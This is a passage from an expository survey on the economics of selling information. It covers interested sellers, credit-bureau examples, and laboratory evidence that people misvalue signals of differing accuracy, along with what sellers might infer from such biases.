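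Splitting the data between firms can also keep prices up. *Pareto-Improving Data-Sharing* describes a 2021 model by Braulin in which consumers' tastes differ along two dimensions. Profits are higher when each firm knows consumers' tastes on a different dimension than when both firms know both dimensions or neither firm knows either.

### When the seller wants a particular action

A seller may care about what the buyer does even if she doesn't compete with him. In *Selling Information While Being an Interested Party*, Castiglioni, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2023) let the seller's benefit depend on the state and the buyer's action. The buyer chooses a version of the information from a menu, pays for it, receives a message and acts. The seller then pays him an amount that depends on the message and the action. They show that she can limit herself to recommending actions. The buyer pays his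 whole budget in advance, and she pays something back only if he follows the recommendation.

Suppose a credit bureau also services loans and earns a fee of 1.5 on each one, whether or not the borrower repays. The lender faces the matching problem, and both sides put the probability of repayment at 0.4, so without information he refuses everyone. If the bureau can use only messages and a price, it does best to provide a free report in which it recommends lending to every repayer and to two-thirds of defaulters. When the bureau recommends a loan, the lender is just willing to make it. He makes 80 loans per 100 applications, and the bureau earns an average of 1.2 per application.

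The bureau can do better by giving the lender no information and paying him 0.2 for every loan. He then lends to everyone, and the bureau keeps 1.3. Each bad loan costs the lender 1 but earns the bureau 1.5, so the bureau would rather compensate him than help him avoid it. If the bureau's fee were 0.5, a bad loan would cost the lender more than it earned the bureau. The bureau would then sell him full information for 0.4 and earn another 0.2 in fees.

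The first case is closer to a *principal-agent problem*, in which one party pays another to take a costly action, than to a sale of information. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that such problems are a special case of their model when the payer can observe the action.

They also find that with a menu, the seller can compute the best combination of messages, prices and repayments in polynomial time, because each type of buyer reveals himself by what he chooses. If she has to offer one message rule to everybody, the same repayments must work for every type at once. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can then come arbitrarily close to the best result in general, even if the number of states is fixed. The problem becomes manageable again if there are only a few types of buyer.

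## Whether people pay for information as the models assume

The buyers in these models update by Bayes' rule and will pay up to the expected improvement in their decision. Experimenters can test both assumptions because they set the prior and the error rates, and so know what each message is worth. They often ask a subject for the highest price he would pay, then draw a price at random. He buys at the random price if it is no higher than his own, so he can't gain by misstating what he would pay.

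### Prices that respond too little to accuracy

The most common finding is that people pay too little for good signals and too much for poor ones. Ambuehl and Li (2018), in *Belief updating and the demand for information*, report that laboratory subjects' valuations rose too slowly as signals became more informative, so subjects undervalued the best ones. Hoffman (2016), in *How Is Information Valued?*, found much the same among businesspeople, who earned money for correctly guessing the price and quality of real websites and could buy a noisy signal of the answers. Those who were usually right should have paid little for the signal, but demand depended on the businesspeople's own accuracy much less than it should have.

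Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, studied 207 subjects who each faced a known chance of drawing a black ball. A black ball cost them $20 unless they had paid $5 for protection. Before deciding on protection, they could buy a warning with known error rates, at a price between $0 and $5. The table applies the paper's formula for a risk-neutral buyer.

| Chance of a black ball | Value of a perfect warning | Value lost if false alarms rise by 10 points | Value lost if missed black balls rise by 10 points |
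|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $1.50 | $0.45 | $0.15 |
| 0.2 | $3.00 | $0.40 | $0.30 |
| 0.3 | $3.50 | $0.35 | $0.45 |
| 0.5 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $0.75 |

Subjects again overpaid for poor warnings and underpaid for good ones. They did not reduce their prices enough for the more expensive kind of error, which was false alarms when black balls were rare and misses when black balls were common. Ugarov and colleagues conclude that subjects probably did not distinguish between the two kinds of error. Neither attitudes to risk nor skill at updating beliefs could fully explain the pattern.

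Guan (2024), in *Experimental Studies on Information Economics*, reports an experiment run with Ryan Oprea and Sevgi Yuksel. Subjects earned $10 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from six blue and four red ones. Before guessing, they could pay to learn which group the ball was in. The experimenters divided the balls into groups in 16 different ways, and learning the group was worth between nothing and $4, depending on the division. When the value differed by $1 between two divisions, the amounts that the 163 subjects in the main analysis would pay differed by only about $0.53.

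Some of this compression may come from the way experimenters ask for prices. Nobody can bid less than zero, so careless answers about a worthless message can only raise its average price. Guan also notes that this method tends to pull answers towards the middle of the scale, and subjects' prices contradicted their own rankings in a quarter of comparisons. But subjects also made mistakes in the rankings, putting the less valuable message first 27% of the time when the difference in value was $1 and 15% of the time when it was larger.

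### Mistakes in updating

Ambuehl and Li attribute their results mainly to the way subjects updated their beliefs. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, measured this directly. They gave 500 people a prior of one half and a symmetric message at one of 16 levels of accuracy. People moved their beliefs too far after messages with accuracy below 0.6 and not far enough after messages with accuracy above about 0.67. If S is the logarithm of the odds that a message is correct, people on average treated it as

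0.88 × S^0.76.

The table shows what this formula implies for an undecided buyer in the matching problem.

| True accuracy | Accuracy he perceives | True value | Value he perceives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.01, but this buyer would pay almost 0.06 for it. That could explain why Ambuehl and Li's subjects disproportionately preferred messages that might give them certainty, though it extrapolates the formula to extreme accuracies. Ugarov and colleagues found no such premium for certainty.

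When Augenblick and colleagues let people buy up to three messages, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. But overreaction to weak messages does not explain why anyone would pay for a useless one. For example, a lender whose belief is 0.7 should pay nothing for a symmetric report of accuracy 0.7. Under the formula above, he perceives its accuracy as 0.68, so a bad report still would not stop him from lending.

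The lender might pay for the report if he ignored his prior. Montanari and Nunnari (2023) found that subjects tended to consult the more reliable of two sources even when their prior was so lopsided that the less reliable one was more informative. They suggest that base-rate neglect, or ignoring the prior, is one important reason. If the lender ignored his prior of 0.7 altogether, he would value the report at 0.2, as an undecided buyer would. If he paid 0.2 for it and followed it, he would be right 70% of the time, the same as without it.

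### Mistakes in valuing

People misjudge what a message is worth even when they can easily use it. In Guan's experiment, subjects could see the groups on the screen, so once they learned the ball's group, they only had to count the colours in it. They made the best guess 98% of the time but still misranked the messages, largely because they disliked detail that couldn't improve their guess.

One message, for example, told subjects whether the ball was in a group of five blue balls or a group of one blue and four red. A more detailed message split the mixed group into three red balls and a pair with one of each colour. Either message lets a subject guess correctly nine times in ten, so each is worth $3. (Guan's text gives eight in ten, which does not match the groups.) Yet 77% of subjects preferred the simpler message. Similarly, 81% correctly ranked the simpler message above a third, less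 valuable one, but only 40% ranked the detailed message above it.

Reminding some subjects of the guesses they had already made for each group did not reduce the aversion to detail. The aversion also remained when the experimenters removed all uncertainty by paying for guesses about all ten balls. Guan concludes that subjects struggle to combine the payoffs from every possible message into one value, which takes more work when the messages are more detailed. About two-thirds of subjects belonged to groups that showed the aversion, while another quarter seemed to like extra detail.

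Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018), in *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, asked 344 subjects to choose a source instead of naming a price. Subjects earned $10 for guessing a ball's colour and knew that one colour had a probability of 0.7, 0.75 or 0.8. Some rounds offered a choice between the experiments (1, 0.7) and (0.7, 1), where A is the more likely colour. These are worth $2.10 and $0.90 at a prior of 0.7, and $1.40 and nothing at 0.8. Only 64% of choices were correct.

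In other rounds, a source either revealed the ball's colour or sent an empty message. The better source was the one more likely to reveal the colour when it was the *less* likely one, and subjects chose that source 52% of the time. They understood the task, since they chose correctly 89% of the time when one source was a garbled version of the other.

About 70% of subjects followed one of four rules with at most two exceptions in 12 choices. Of these subjects, 35% chose optimally, and another 35% always chose the source biased towards the colour they already thought more likely. Another 17% always chose the source biased against that colour, and 13% chose the source most likely to give them certainty. Many defended their rules with careful but mistaken arguments about probability.

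Errors in updating did not explain these choices. Charness and colleagues also assigned every source to 158 of the subjects and asked what they would believe after each message. In both the optimal and the confirmation-seeking groups, subjects whose stated beliefs ranked the two sources correctly were no more likely than the others to choose the better one. Subjects also weren't defending an opinion they cared about, since the colours meant nothing to them and changed from round to round.

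### Information that changes no decision

When information can't affect any decision, people often want it anyway. In the five experiments of *The demand for and avoidance of information*, with 2,361 participants, people were keener to learn things that seemed important, that answered a question they had just encountered, or that they expected to be good news. Ugarov and colleagues cite a survey in which 73% of Americans said they would rather have a free full-body scan than $1,000, although physicians don't recommend such scans for healthy people. (The choice was hypothetical, and some respondents may have expected to act on the result.)

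Guan suggests that people dislike useless detail because it takes effort to work out how a message will help them make a decision. When they have no decision to make, they don't need to do that work, and they may want the detail out of curiosity. So a seller can't assume that buyers who enjoy extra detail in a newspaper will also pay for it in a credit report. Even in news, people don't always want more information. In surveys of more than 15,000 Americans, described in *Do People Value More Informative News?* (2019), respondents who came to believe that a newspaper was less likely to suppress information wanted to read it less.

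Some people refuse full information even when it is free, which no buyer in the matching problem would do. The University of Michigan's *OK, doc—just give it to me…skewed?* describes experiments on medical tests, intelligence tests and lotteries. Some of the people who refused full information accepted *positively skewed* information, which resolves more of the uncertainty about the good outcome than about the bad one. A seller might therefore add noise to reach people who dislike certainty, as well as those put off by the price.

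### What a seller could do with such buyers

These experiments measured what buyers do, but did not let a seller adjust her menu in response. The calculations that follow are therefore inferences.

Suppose that lenders' beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a lender will pay up to 1/8 + V/2 for a message whose true value to him is V. The slope of one half is close to that in Guan's data, and the 1/8 keeps the average amount lenders would pay for full information equal to its average true value, 1/4. If the seller offers only full information, her revenue-maximizing price is 3/16, compared with 1/4 if lenders would pay up to V. Three-quarters of lenders buy instead of half, and revenue per lender rises from 0.125 to 0.141. One lender in eight pays more than the information is worth to him.

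The seller can earn more by also selling a useless report. Suppose she charges 1/4 for full information and 1/8 for a symmetric report of accuracy 0.7. Lenders with beliefs between 1/4 and 3/4 buy full information. Everyone else buys the report, although each of them is too confident for it to change their decision. Revenue rises to 0.1875, which is 50% more than from Bayesian buyers, where adding a noisy version could not raise revenue. Averaged over all lenders in the market, those who buy full information gain 1/16 and the others lose 1/16, so buyers as a whole gain nothing.

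The cheap report has to be poor, because if its accuracy were above 0.75 at the same price, every buyer of full information would switch to it. The calculation also assumes that people choose between products in line with the prices they state for each, but Guan's subjects often did not. Lenders who buy the report repeatedly might notice that they never act on it. Augenblick and colleagues found that subjects misread messages less as they gained experience.

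The menu for optimists at 2/3 and sceptics at 1/6 would earn much less if buyers didn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. It offered full information at 1/3 and the experiment (2/3, 1) at 1/9. A buyer who looks only at average accuracy treats the experiment as (5/6, 5/6). The sceptic already expects to be right five times in six, so he thinks the experiment is worthless and buys nothing. The optimist thinks it is worth 1/6, so he buys it instead of full information. The seller's revenue falls from 2/9 to 1/18 per lender, and she would earn more by selling full information to everyone at 1/6.

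Confirmation-seeking buyers would do less damage. The experiment (2/3, 1) sends too many bad reports, so it favours the sceptic's belief over the optimist's. Among such buyers, sceptics would like it and optimists would avoid it, as the seller wants. But she might have to describe it carefully. If she advertised it as a service that finds two-thirds of good borrowers and otherwise stays silent, the same sceptics might think it was biased against their view.

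Sellers may also have less reason to fear that buyers will combine cheap versions. In another of Guan's experiments, 100 subjects chose between two pairs of sources, one of which would raise their accuracy ten percentage points more than the other. They chose the better pair only 56% of the time, compared with 77% when Guan had already combined each pair into a single source. Most ignored the source that both pairs had in common and compared the other two in isolation. Augenblick and colleagues likewise found that people react too little to the number of messages they receive. Many buyers might therefore miss a profitable bundle, though a reseller could identify it and offer it to them already combined.

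Guan and Sen Geng let subjects design messages in a game about trust rather than a sale. One player, the designer, chose how to divide the gains from an investment and how accurately a message would reveal the division, and the other decided whether to invest. Some designers chose a fair division and the most informative message, while others kept everything and chose the least informative one. Investors usually interpreted accurate messages correctly, but some trusted designers who had chosen vague ones, without considering why someone offering a fair division would obscure it.
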